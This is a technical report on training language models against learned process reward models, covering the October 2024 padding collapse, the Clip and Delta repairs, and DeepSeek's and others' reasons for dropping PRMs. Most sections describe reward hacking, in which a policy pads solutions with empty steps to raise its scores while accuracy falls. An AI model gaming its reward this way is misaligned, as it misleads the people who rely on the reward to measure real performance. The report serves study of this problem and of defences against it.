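# Training collapses when language models are optimized against learned process reward models

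## Process reward models and how to read a training run that uses one

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution. Given a problem and the solution so far, it returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how sound the latest step is. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Both models are learned from examples, so both make mistakes. A verifiable reward, which some papers call the success reward, comes from a fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known one.

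Researchers first used PRMs to check answers and later tried them as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. The model being trained is called the policy. In several runs published between 2024 and 2026, the PRM's scores rose while the policy's final answers stopped improving or got much worse. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

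Papers in this area use "step" both for a segment of a solution and for a round of training. In this report, a step, or reasoning step, is always a segment of a solution, often a line or a paragraph, and a round of training is an update. For example, a run may last 500 updates while the policy writes solutions of four or five steps.

### Where the step labels come from

To train a PRM, a team needs solutions with each step labeled correct or incorrect. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected such labels at DeepMind for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a model's solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The finished dataset was small, with 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions.

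OpenAI did the same on a much larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) released PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection of competition questions. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), and in most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, then retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process. The PRM is trained to predict the label a person gave a step from the text up to the end of that step. All the labelled solutions came from one fixed generator, so the PRM learned to catch that model's errors, and its training data included none from a policy that had trained against its scores.

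Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated labels automatically. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, had a second model (the "completer") finish the solution eight times, and checked how many endings reached the known answer. If three of the eight do, the soft label is 3/8. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise. The team trained its PRM on hard labels. On 160 steps that they also labelled by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step, and accuracy declined with more completions. With enough attempts, a completer sometimes reaches the right answer from a faulty step.

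A completion label therefore estimates the chance of success from a given step onward, while a human label records whether a person judged that step correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs trained on several kinds of label, using ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of performance on faulty and on correct solutions, out of 100) of 56.5. The one trained on 860,000 completion-labelled samples reached 40.1, and one trained on a language model's judgments of the steps in those same 860,000 solutions reached 46.5. Labels still come mostly from people or from sampled completions, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs.

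PRMs also differ in what they output. A discriminative PRM produces a number for each step. A generative PRM writes a critique and then uses it to judge the step (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). Both are trained models, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that PRMs therefore reintroduce, for individual steps, the vulnerability to gaming that rule-checked rewards had removed for final answers.

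### Why people expected PRMs to help training

The early case for PRMs rested on best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM ranks them, and only the top one counts. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used this method with N = 1,860 to solve 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. Their PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting at every N they tested, and the gap widened as N grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

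They also gave an explanation that seemed to apply to training too. When a long wrong solution gets a single verdict, the learner has to work out where it went wrong, whereas step scores show where the error is. They did not train the generator this way, but called it a natural next step.

The first attempts gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on their PRM's step scores and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training it on an ORM instead gave 81.8% and 31.3%. Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage. Their PRM-trained model got 12.9% of final answers wrong, and their best ORM-trained model got 12.7% wrong. Their method was gentler than most later ones, since it picked the best of 96 candidates for each step and then trained the policy to imitate the result. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*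 (2023), Pan, Lialin and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a PRM built from PRM800K. Every way they tried of combining the step scores lowered accuracy on MATH, though some raised it on GSM8K. The model was very small, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

Ranking solutions from a fixed model is easier for a PRM than supplying the reward for training, because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates. The Math-Shepherd results hint at this. Before reinforcement learning, the PRM's pick from 256 solutions was right on 37.3% of the MATH test problems, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning had improved the policy, the majority vote did better, with 42.3% against 41.1% for the PRM's pick. Wang and colleagues suspected that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy.

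Best-of-N evaluation can also overstate a PRM's quality, because it grades only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on such solutions and found that, on average, every earlier open PRM in their comparison located the error in fewer than half of them. Four of these PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses, so they were working much like ORMs. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) reported that reward models that do well in selection may fail to help training, or may harm it.

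### What happens in one update

Each update begins with the policy sampling several solutions to each problem in a batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64 solutions per problem, and *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used eight for each of 64 problems. The PRM then scores every step, and a rule may also check the final answers.

Next, the training program computes a return for each point in each solution, which is the total reward from that point on. It subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would ordinarily earn, to get the advantage. Finally, it adjusts the policy's weights so that text with a positive advantage becomes more probable and text with a negative advantage becomes less probable. The next update starts with fresh samples.

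The common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the return, and limits how far one update can move the policy.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops that network and compares each solution with the average for its group, the solutions to the same problem, scaled by the group's spread.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each solution with the average of the *other* solutions in its group.

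Suppose four solutions to one problem earn verifiable rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Under RLOO, each correct solution has a baseline of 1/3 and gets an advantage of 2/3, and each wrong one gets −2/3. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Step scores are appealing partly because they can still distinguish between four wrong solutions.

Most runs add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the starting one. In the PPO version the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) becomes

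reward − β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference model)

so text that the policy now favours far more than the reference model did costs something to produce. The penalty exists to stop the policy from over-optimizing the reward model, and β sets its strength. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Cheng and colleagues 0.001. Pan and colleagues settled on 0.2 and found that the choice mattered for stability. These algorithms apply the penalty in different ways, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. In any case the penalty only puts a price on drift. If the PRM pays enough for a bad habit, the policy can still come out ahead.

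### Sum, minimum and last score

A PRM returns a list of scores, and someone has to decide how to combine them. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take three answers to one problem, each with four steps and with invented scores:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | **3.0** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 2.7 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.95 | 2.55 | 0.5 | **0.95** |

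A ranks first by the sum of the step scores, despite its doubtful third step. B ranks first by the minimum score because it has no bad step, and A ranks last. C ranks first by the last score because it ended well despite a weak start.

To select among solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Using the minimum score instead made little difference (77.6% against 78.2% for the product). When a PRM is trained on completion labels, each score predicts whether the final answer will be correct, and the last prediction is based on the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on these labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on other labels. *SPARE* (2025), a paper on automatic step labelling, also reported its best results with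 the last score.

Reinforcement learning traditionally adds rewards up. Under this sum rule, the return at each step is that step's score plus the scores of all later steps. For answer A the four returns are 3.0, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9, so the doubtful third step gets a higher return than the sound fourth because more follows it. The baseline corrects some of this, depending on how a team computes it. The sum also grows with length. If B began with four lines restating the question, each scored 0.9, its sum would rise from 2.7 to 6.3, while its minimum and last score would not change. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained learned to exploit this by padding their solutions with empty steps. The minimum rule, which Cheng and colleagues introduced into training, credits the lowest score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and nothing to later steps.

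### The curves to watch

Four curves show most of what happens in a run: the learned reward, the accuracy of final answers, the length of the solutions, and the number of reasoning steps in them. Accuracy may come from a separate benchmark or from the verifiable reward on the training problems. Some teams log the verifiable reward even when the policy never trains on it, which gives them a useful independent check. Length and step count often help explain changes in reward and accuracy. For example, if the summed reward and the number of steps both double, the average step scores no higher than before.

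Reward curves under the sum rule and the minimum rule are on different scales, so their heights can't be compared. A table of final results may describe the best saved version of the policy rather than the last one, as in Cheng and colleagues. Any later loss of accuracy then shows only in the curves.

The divergence is the point where accuracy stalls or falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Flat accuracy alone is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the reasoning may be changing even when accuracy isn't. Uesato and colleagues had two systems with similar final-answer error rates, 16.6% and 14.8%, but 12.4% of the first system's correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with only 4.4% of the second's. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat may be reasoning better, or it may have picked up a harmless mannerism that the PRM scores highly, so someone has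 to read the solutions to find out.

The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the learned reward rises while accuracy falls. In one run by Cheng and colleagues that used PRM scores alone, the learned reward rose at around update 270 while the verifiable reward dropped sharply. A collapse is a large loss of accuracy, often to below that of the starting model.

**When reward and accuracy fall together**, the policy is not gaining even by the PRM's standard, so a flaw in the PRM cannot be the whole explanation. Training may have become unstable, or another part of the reward may be at fault. Cheng and colleagues recorded a case at update 365 of a run that combined PRM scores with verifiable rewards. The answer checker had begun to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and reward and accuracy both fell within five updates. A monitor that checked only for a widening gap between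 the two curves could have missed it.

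## The first detailed report, October 2024: solutions padded with empty steps

In October 2024 Gao and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and OpenPsi, published the first detailed account of a policy exploiting a PRM during training. Developers of some strong mathematics models had used learned reward models in reinforcement learning, but their reports did not make clear whether the reward model added any benefit to a rule that checks the answer. Gao and colleagues trained the same policy with several rewards and compared the results.

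### The set-up

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the team trained with PPO. For training, they used only the questions and final answers from MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems. They tested the policy on MATH.

Their PRM started from the same 1.5B model as the policy, and its labels followed the Math-Shepherd recipe. A larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the team kept the questions with both right and wrong solutions. The same model then generated eight completions from each step, which the team used to assign hard labels.

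The policy was trained to maximize the average of

α × (sum of the PRM's step scores) + Correct − β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

where Correct is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the experiments the team gave the step scores a weight of 1, the right answer a weight of 5 and the penalty a weight of 0.1. A right answer was therefore worth as much as five perfect steps, and in a solution of four or five steps it would have been the largest part of the reward.

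Each batch had 1,024 questions with eight solutions each. Runs lasted five epochs (passes through the training questions) and took about eight hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

### Accuracy with and without the PRM

The team measured accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most probable next token, and with sampling, in which it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

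| Reward | When measured | Greedy (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Verifiable reward | end of run | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Verifiable reward + ORM | end of run | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Verifiable reward + PRM | epoch 1 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Verifiable reward + normalized PRM | epoch 2 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Verifiable reward + normalized PRM | epoch 5 | 12.4 | 12.8 |

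With the PRM's scores added, the policy lost more than half of its greedy accuracy in the first epoch. Gao and colleagues reported this early figure because accuracy degraded significantly in later epochs, so the table probably understates the damage. They gave the epoch but not the number of updates, so the timing is hard to compare with later runs.

The policy scored only about two points below its starting level after one epoch when measured by sampling, although it was far behind the run without the PRM. Sampling beat greedy decoding, which is unusual, and the starting model showed the opposite pattern. This may be because greedy decoding always picks the most probable continuation, which for this policy had become more padding, while sampling sometimes picks a different one.

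The team also tried normalizing the PRM's scores, following *DeepSeekMath*. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. After two epochs, the policy's accuracy was within a point of the run that used only the verifiable reward, so normalization would have appeared to work if training had stopped there. In the third epoch, accuracy began to drop sharply.

In the run with plain PRM scores, solution length and the number of reasoning steps rose significantly. With the ORM, both stayed close to their values in the run with the verifiable reward alone.

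### Why the ORM made no difference

An ORM scores a solution once, however many steps it has, so a policy can't earn the score again by adding lines. Gao and colleagues suggested that the ORM brought no gain because an estimate of correctness adds little when the training program can check correctness directly. The comparison doesn't show that an ORM is safe as the sole reward, since the answer checker's reward was weighted five times as heavily as the ORM's.

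Their introduction says that *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO with a reward model "only results in performance degeneration". The results in that paper are much milder. Havrilla and colleagues trained 7B and 13B Llama-2 models on grade-school word problems, with an ORM as the reward model. In runs that started from models fine-tuned on worked solutions, adding the ORM raised the 7B model's greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 44% to 46% and left the 13B model's at 51%. Without that fine-tuning, final accuracy was lower with the ORM than without it, at 29% instead of 32% for the 7B model and 38% instead of 41% for the 13B model. Those models had started at 5% and 3%, so they still improved greatly with the ORM.

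Reading the quoted phrase as training with a reward model as the only reward fits no better, because Havrilla and colleagues describe the ORM as extra guidance and compare it with using the ground truth alone. They concluded that the ORM sped up learning at first but brought little or no final benefit. They saw policies collapse because the drift penalty was too weak or the sampling temperature was too high for a model without fine-tuning. Their paper records no collapse caused by a PRM.

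### What the policy was writing

Gao and colleagues read the solutions from the PRM run and found many short steps that contributed nothing. As the solutions grew longer, the steps shrank to single words and even emoji.

The paper gives one example, in which the problem is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and so on. The solution begins with "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, followed by "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Establish formula" (0.96), "Plug numbers into formula" (0.94) and "Solve" (0.93). The printed text then has a gap, followed by a step containing only a symbol (0.20), "ready" (0.12) and the last step, "nothing" (0.13). The return for the whole solution was 146.42.

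The first five steps name the stages of a solution without carrying any of them out. The "Establish formula" step contains no formula, and the "Solve" step contains no solution. The PRM still gave each of the five more than 0.9. The scores at the end are low but above zero, so under the sum rule those steps still add to the total reward.

The labels help explain the high scores. The labelling rule detects steps that damage a solution, but not useless ones. An empty line after a sound beginning doesn't stop the completer from reaching the answer, so the rule would often mark it correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a related weakness in PRMs trained to classify each step as a separate example. Because they judge each step without its context, they may give later steps high scores even when the first steps are wrong.

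### The arithmetic of padding

Suppose the real steps of a solution have a total score of S, and the policy adds n filler lines that each score c. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the return is

S + c × n + 5 if the answer is right, or S + c × n if it is wrong.

For any c above zero, this grows as the policy keeps writing, until the solution reaches its maximum length. Lowering the PRM's scores for filler slows the growth but can't reverse it, because the scores never go below zero. Even if the PRM gave every filler line exactly 0, it still wouldn't penalize padding.

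The three filler scores in the printed example average 0.15. At that rate, 34 filler lines add 5.1 points, slightly more than the 5 points for a correct answer. Six lines like "Solve", at 0.93 each, also add more than a correct answer. The printed solution must have at least 142 steps to reach its return of 146.42, because no step can score more than 1 and a correct answer adds only 5.

Accuracy collapsed even though the answer checker ran throughout and gave every correct solution 5 points. A padded correct solution would have earned 5 points more than an equally padded wrong one, but PPO strengthens whatever earns more than its predicted return. Once some solutions have dozens more steps than others, differences in length can change the reward by far more than 5 points, and correctness then has only a small effect on each update. If empty headings score above 0.9, training also does little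 to encourage the calculations that would lead to a right answer.

The drift penalty was too small to stop the padding, at least with the stated weights. Suppose the policy has become almost certain to write a particular filler line, which the reference model would write with probability p. The penalty for that line is then 0.1 × log(1/p), using the natural logarithm. A line scored 0.15 still produces a net gain if p is above about 22%, and a line scored 0.95 does so even if p is as low as 1 in 13,000. The penalty per line probably shrinks as the padding continues, since a language model that has just read fifty similar lines tends to give another one a higher probability.

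### A test without any training

To check this explanation, Gao and colleagues padded solutions by hand and compared their returns with those of the originals. This tested the reward separately from the policy's learning.

In one of their examples, Tom has 220 baseball cards, wants to keep at least half and must divide the rest equally among five brothers. A short solution reaches the right answer, 110. The team padded such solutions in three ways: adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end" after the answer, repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence. None of these additions improves the solution, so they should not raise a sound reward.

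When the return was the plain sum of PRM scores, adding nonsense steps and repeating the middle step each raised it enormously. The reward therefore had this flaw before training began, and the policy only had to produce such steps to exploit it.

The team tested two common remedies the same way. A length penalty subtracts from the score for each step, and length normalization divides the summed score by the number of steps to give an average. Under the length penalty, adding nonsense steps or repeating middle steps still raised the score substantially. With enough repetitions of the final sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

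Penalizing each step or averaging the step scores can still reward padding. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, a nonsense line scoring 0.15 lowers the total reward by 0.35, but repeating a sound step that scores 0.95 still adds 0.45. A penalty of 0.96 would stop the repetition, but it would also make the net reward negative for nearly every genuine step. With averaging, any extra line that scores above the current average raises it. A solution with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 averages 0.7, and adding ten copies of a line scoring 0.9 would raise that to about 0.87.

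### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, both of which put a ceiling on what the step scores can add up to. The first, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each PRM score r with

min(r − η, 0).

Clip gives a step zero reward if it scores above the threshold and a negative reward if it scores below. It resembles a length penalty of η per step, except that the result is capped at zero, so repeating a good step adds no reward. If the threshold is well chosen, most steps get zero and the PRM only penalizes doubtful ones.

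The second repair, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one. In a solution of K steps with scores r₁ to r_K, the rewards are

- r_k − r_(k+1) for every step before the second-to-last,
- r_(K−1) for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which the answer checker already covers.

Taken singly these rewards look odd, because a step earns more when the next one is worse. They make sense once the training program adds them up. In a solution of eight steps, the return from the fifth step onward is

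(r₅ − r₆) + (r₆ − r₇) + r₇ = r₅.

Everything after r₅ cancels, so each step is left with its own score plus the reward for the final answer, and later steps can't add to it. The cancellation is exact only if the program doesn't discount later rewards.

The eight printed steps of the sequence problem show the effect. The table gives the return from each step onward, calculated as if these steps were a complete solution and without the answer reward or the drift penalty. The paper doesn't fix one threshold for Clip, so the 0.5 used here is an invented value.

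| Step | PRM score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand pattern | 0.98 | 5.23 | −1.05 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Find known numbers | 0.97 | 4.25 | −1.05 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Establish formula | 0.96 | 3.28 | −1.05 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Plug numbers into formula | 0.94 | 2.32 | −1.05 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Solve | 0.93 | 1.38 | −1.05 | 0.93 | 0 |
| (a symbol) | 0.20 | 0.45 | −1.05 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
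| ready | 0.12 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| nothing | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.37 | 0 | 0 |

Adding another hundred filler lines, each with a reward of 0.15, raises the plain sum for the whole solution from 5.23 to 20.23. Under Clip, the sum falls from −1.05 to −36.05. Under Delta, the return at the first step stays at 0.98, and with Clip and Delta together it stays at 0.

The upper rows show that Clip alone penalizes the first five steps for all the filler after them, even though those five steps scored well. Applying Delta after Clip removes this effect, so each low-scoring step carries only its own penalty.

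With the study's weights, Delta limits the return of any solution to 6 points, 5 of them for the right answer. That restores the balance the team presumably intended when they chose the weights. Neither repair makes the PRM's scores more accurate. "Solve" keeps its 0.93 under Delta and isn't penalized under Clip, so a policy could still learn to write steps that the PRM scores highly, but it can't increase its return by writing more of them. Cheng and colleagues later identified the same flaw in the sum rule, that the possible range of the return grows with the number of steps. Their minimum rule also bounds that range.

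### Results with the repairs

All the repaired runs on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct completed all five epochs without collapsing. With greedy decoding, Clip alone reached 30.3% accuracy on MATH, Delta alone 30.7%, and the two together 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the verifiable reward. With sampling, the figures were 28.4%, 28.0% and 28.2%, compared with 27.1% for the verifiable reward.

Gao and colleagues then trained five more Qwen models with both repairs. Here are the MATH results for all six, in percent. "VR" is the verifiable reward alone, and "VR + PRM" adds the repaired step scores.

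| Policy | Greedy: start | VR | VR + PRM | Sampling: start | VR | VR + PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 16.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.3 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
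| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

The repaired PRM added about 0.4 points to greedy accuracy on average and about 1.2 points to sampling accuracy. The sampling gain is more convincing because it appears in all six models. The greedy gains are small enough to be partly due to chance, and the tables give only one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

Larger batches improved accuracy more than the repaired PRM did. For Qwen2-1.5B, trained on the verifiable reward alone, going from one solution per question to eight raised greedy accuracy from 29.1% to 30.6%, a larger gain than the repaired PRM then added. For Qwen2-7B, raising the number of questions per batch from 1,024 to 4,096 added 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 from the PRM.

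The paper's summary is a little more favourable than its figures. It reports gains for every model on every measure except the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B. But on Pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, the repaired PRM made no difference to Qwen2-1.5B (61.7% with or without it), and Qwen2-7B did slightly worse with it (83.2% against 83.4%). The largest gain in the table, from 52.8% to 81.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also has little to do with the PRM. The starting model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, and training on the verifiable reward alone had already brought it to 80.0%.

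The repairs prevented the collapse, and the PRM then contributed a modest improvement. The evidence for the collapse is narrower than the evidence for the repairs, because Gao and colleagues report unrepaired PRM scores only for the smallest general model, paired with a PRM of the same size. A larger PRM might have given the empty steps lower scores.

Padding appeared again with a larger policy. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports runs that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores and no verifiable reward. With an ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on MATH problems fell and the solutions became long and repetitive, with a repetition score close to its maximum of 1. Because these runs didn't reward correct answers, they don't show whether such a reward would have protected a 7B policy any better than it protected the 1.5B one. Other teams later saw similar behavior,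 including single steps split into several under generative PRMs and needless comments in code.

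## What DeepSeek and other developers said in 2025 about dropping process reward models

In January 2025, three months after Gao and colleagues described their padded solutions, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which covers two models built on the same 671-billion-parameter base. The results of the first, R1-Zero, made step scores look unnecessary. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and two rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer (or, for code, passing the tests) and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Over thousands of updates, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The second model, R1, also had supervised training on worked examples and reached 79.8%.

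DeepSeek wrote that it used no neural reward model, outcome or process, for R1-Zero because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". Near the end of the paper, it listed process reward models (PRMs) and tree search under "Unsuccessful Attempts", and made the stronger claim that introducing a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

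DeepSeek knew process reward models well. It cites Math-Shepherd and *DeepSeekMath* as its own earlier work, and *DeepSeekMath* had reported gains from step-level rewards.

### The reasons DeepSeek gave

DeepSeek's first objection is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. In the grade-school problems of earlier work, a step could be a line. R1-Zero's solutions run to thousands of tokens and often backtrack. In one published example, the policy stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and returns to the original equation. It isn't obvious whether the abandoned algebra is one step or several. If line breaks mark the steps, the policy controls how many steps it gets credit for, which is what Gao and colleagues' policy exploited.

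The second objection is that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels generated by models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek made a related argument in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It was explaining why it preferred GRPO to PPO, which needs a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution. That prediction is unreliable for long solutions because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. A PRM trained on completion labels has to make much the same prediction.

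The third reason is reward hacking and the work needed to fix it. Developers have to retrain the PRM as the policy changes, and DeepSeek said this takes extra computing and complicates the whole training process. Even without retraining, a PRM has to process every solution in full, whereas an answer checker doesn't need a model in GPU memory.

DeepSeek's conclusion is milder than the word "inevitably" suggests. It found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged that in reinforcement learning their advantages "are limited compared to the additional computational overhead". This suggests that the PRM helped a little, and DeepSeek does not report a loss of accuracy like the one Gao and colleagues measured.

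### What evidence came with the statement

The passage on PRMs refers to "our experiments", but DeepSeek did not report the size of the PRM or the policy, the source of the labels, the rule for combining step scores, the number of updates or the accuracy with and without the PRM. Neither the January paper nor any of the supplement's 16 figures shows a PRM training curve. DeepSeek added technical clarifications in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), but the wording of the PRM passage stayed essentially the same.

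DeepSeek backed its claim that hacking is inevitable by citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. (This is a different Gao from the lead author of the October 2024 experiments.) The paper covers reward models that give one score to a whole response, so it supports the general worry about optimizing against a learned reward but doesn't test step scores.

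It is also unclear which policy DeepSeek trained with a PRM. The company placed its failed attempts "in the early stages" of the project. Elsewhere in the *Nature* supplement, it said its initial experiments used models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek did not say whether it trained these models with a PRM. If it did, a poor result would be hard to blame on the PRM, since the models were already struggling. Repetition would not identify the cause either, because it is also common when a policy games step scores. However, in the PRM passage DeepSeek refers to "large-scale" reinforcement learning, which may mean it used one of the bigger models it turned to later.

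### A published curve for a different reward model

DeepSeek published one chart of reward hacking, for a reward model that was not a PRM. R1-Zero had no learned reward. R1's last stage of training kept rules for mathematics, code and logic but added learned reward models for general requests. One of the learned models, built on human preferences, scored the helpfulness of the final summary that a user would read, not the reasoning before it.

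DeepSeek's chart covers about 700 updates, during which the helpfulness reward rises while the policy's success rate on Codeforces programming problems falls. The success-rate axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the rate fell by at most eight percentage points, much less than in the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw. DeepSeek attributed the effect to biases or errors in the reward model. It printed no responses from the run, so readers can't tell what the policy had learned to write.

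This is first-hand evidence from DeepSeek's training that a learned reward stopped tracking a useful skill. It is weak evidence about PRMs in particular, because the helpfulness model never scored a reasoning step.

DeepSeek still accepted some learned judges. The supplement lists two kinds of reward that resisted hacking well: fixed rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. Like a PRM, the language model is a neural network, but it has a reference answer to check against, which a PRM usually lacks for an intermediate step. DeepSeek acknowledged that checking against references works poorly for long-form writing and other tasks without a definite answer.

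### What other developers said and did

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, posted *Kimi k1.5* (2025) on January 22, the same day as DeepSeek's paper. Moonshot reported strong results "without relying on" tree search, value functions or PRMs. It also gave a reason for avoiding step-by-step credit that is unrelated to reward hacking. Compared with a step that leads straight to the answer, step-by-step credit penalizes a mistake that the policy later notices and corrects, although a policy needs practice at recovering from mistakes to solve hard problems. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize the corrected mistake.

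If Moonshot is right, the problem would remain even with a PRM that never misjudged a step. But the argument rests on a hypothetical case, and its strength depends on how the reward is set up, because a PRM could in principle reward the correction as well as penalize the error.

Microsoft researchers kept a PRM in rStar-Math, also from January 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), tree search produced solutions in which each step included runnable Python code, and the policy trained on the solutions that passed the checks. The team improved the policy and the PRM together over four rounds, and a model with 7 billion parameters reached 90.0% on MATH. This required the repeated retraining that DeepSeek considered a burden, though with much smaller models. DeepSeek had tried a similar method, alternating between tree search and retraining a model that scored partial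 solutions, but found it hard to keep improving the policy.

rStar-Math doesn't refute DeepSeek's warning about hacking. Its policy learned from checked solutions, which puts less pressure on a PRM than reinforcement learning that directly maximizes the PRM's scores.

By August 2025 the same research group had moved to rewarding final answers only. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python, and it reached 80.6% on AIME 2024 after 510 updates. They wrote that outcome-only reward "effectively avoids reward hacking". That is too strong as a general claim, since Cheng and colleagues saw an answer checker start accepting long, repetitive solutions.

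Shang and colleagues also acknowledged a drawback of rewarding only the final answer. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of Python calls with errors in correct solutions fell at first, then levelled off at around 10% for one model and 15% for another. A correct answer received the full reward however many errors came before it, so training put little pressure on the policy to reduce them further.

They did not subtract points for these errors because they thought a penalty in the reward would encourage reward hacking. They sampled more solutions than they needed and, among the correct ones, favoured those with few code errors and formatting problems. They chose the incorrect solutions at random to preserve a variety of mistakes. The quality of the intermediate work therefore affected which solutions the policy trained on, but not the reward for any of them. Selection still puts pressure on the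 policy, which could presumably learn to avoid difficult code. But the error messages come from a Python interpreter, which is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

The French company Mistral did not score individual reasoning steps when training its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (June 2025). A response earned 0.1 for the required format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. It could also gain 0.1 for keeping to the user's language and lose up to 0.1 for approaching the length limit.

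Mistral's approach also shows how a developer can manage without one of the main attractions of PRMs, their ability to distinguish between wrong solutions. Mistral left a problem out of the update when its solutions were all wrong or all right. It had already cut its mathematics problems from about 699,000 to 38,000, largely by removing those that were too easy or too hard. This works for a developer with many problems that have known answers, but it doesn't help a policy with problems it can't yet solve at all.

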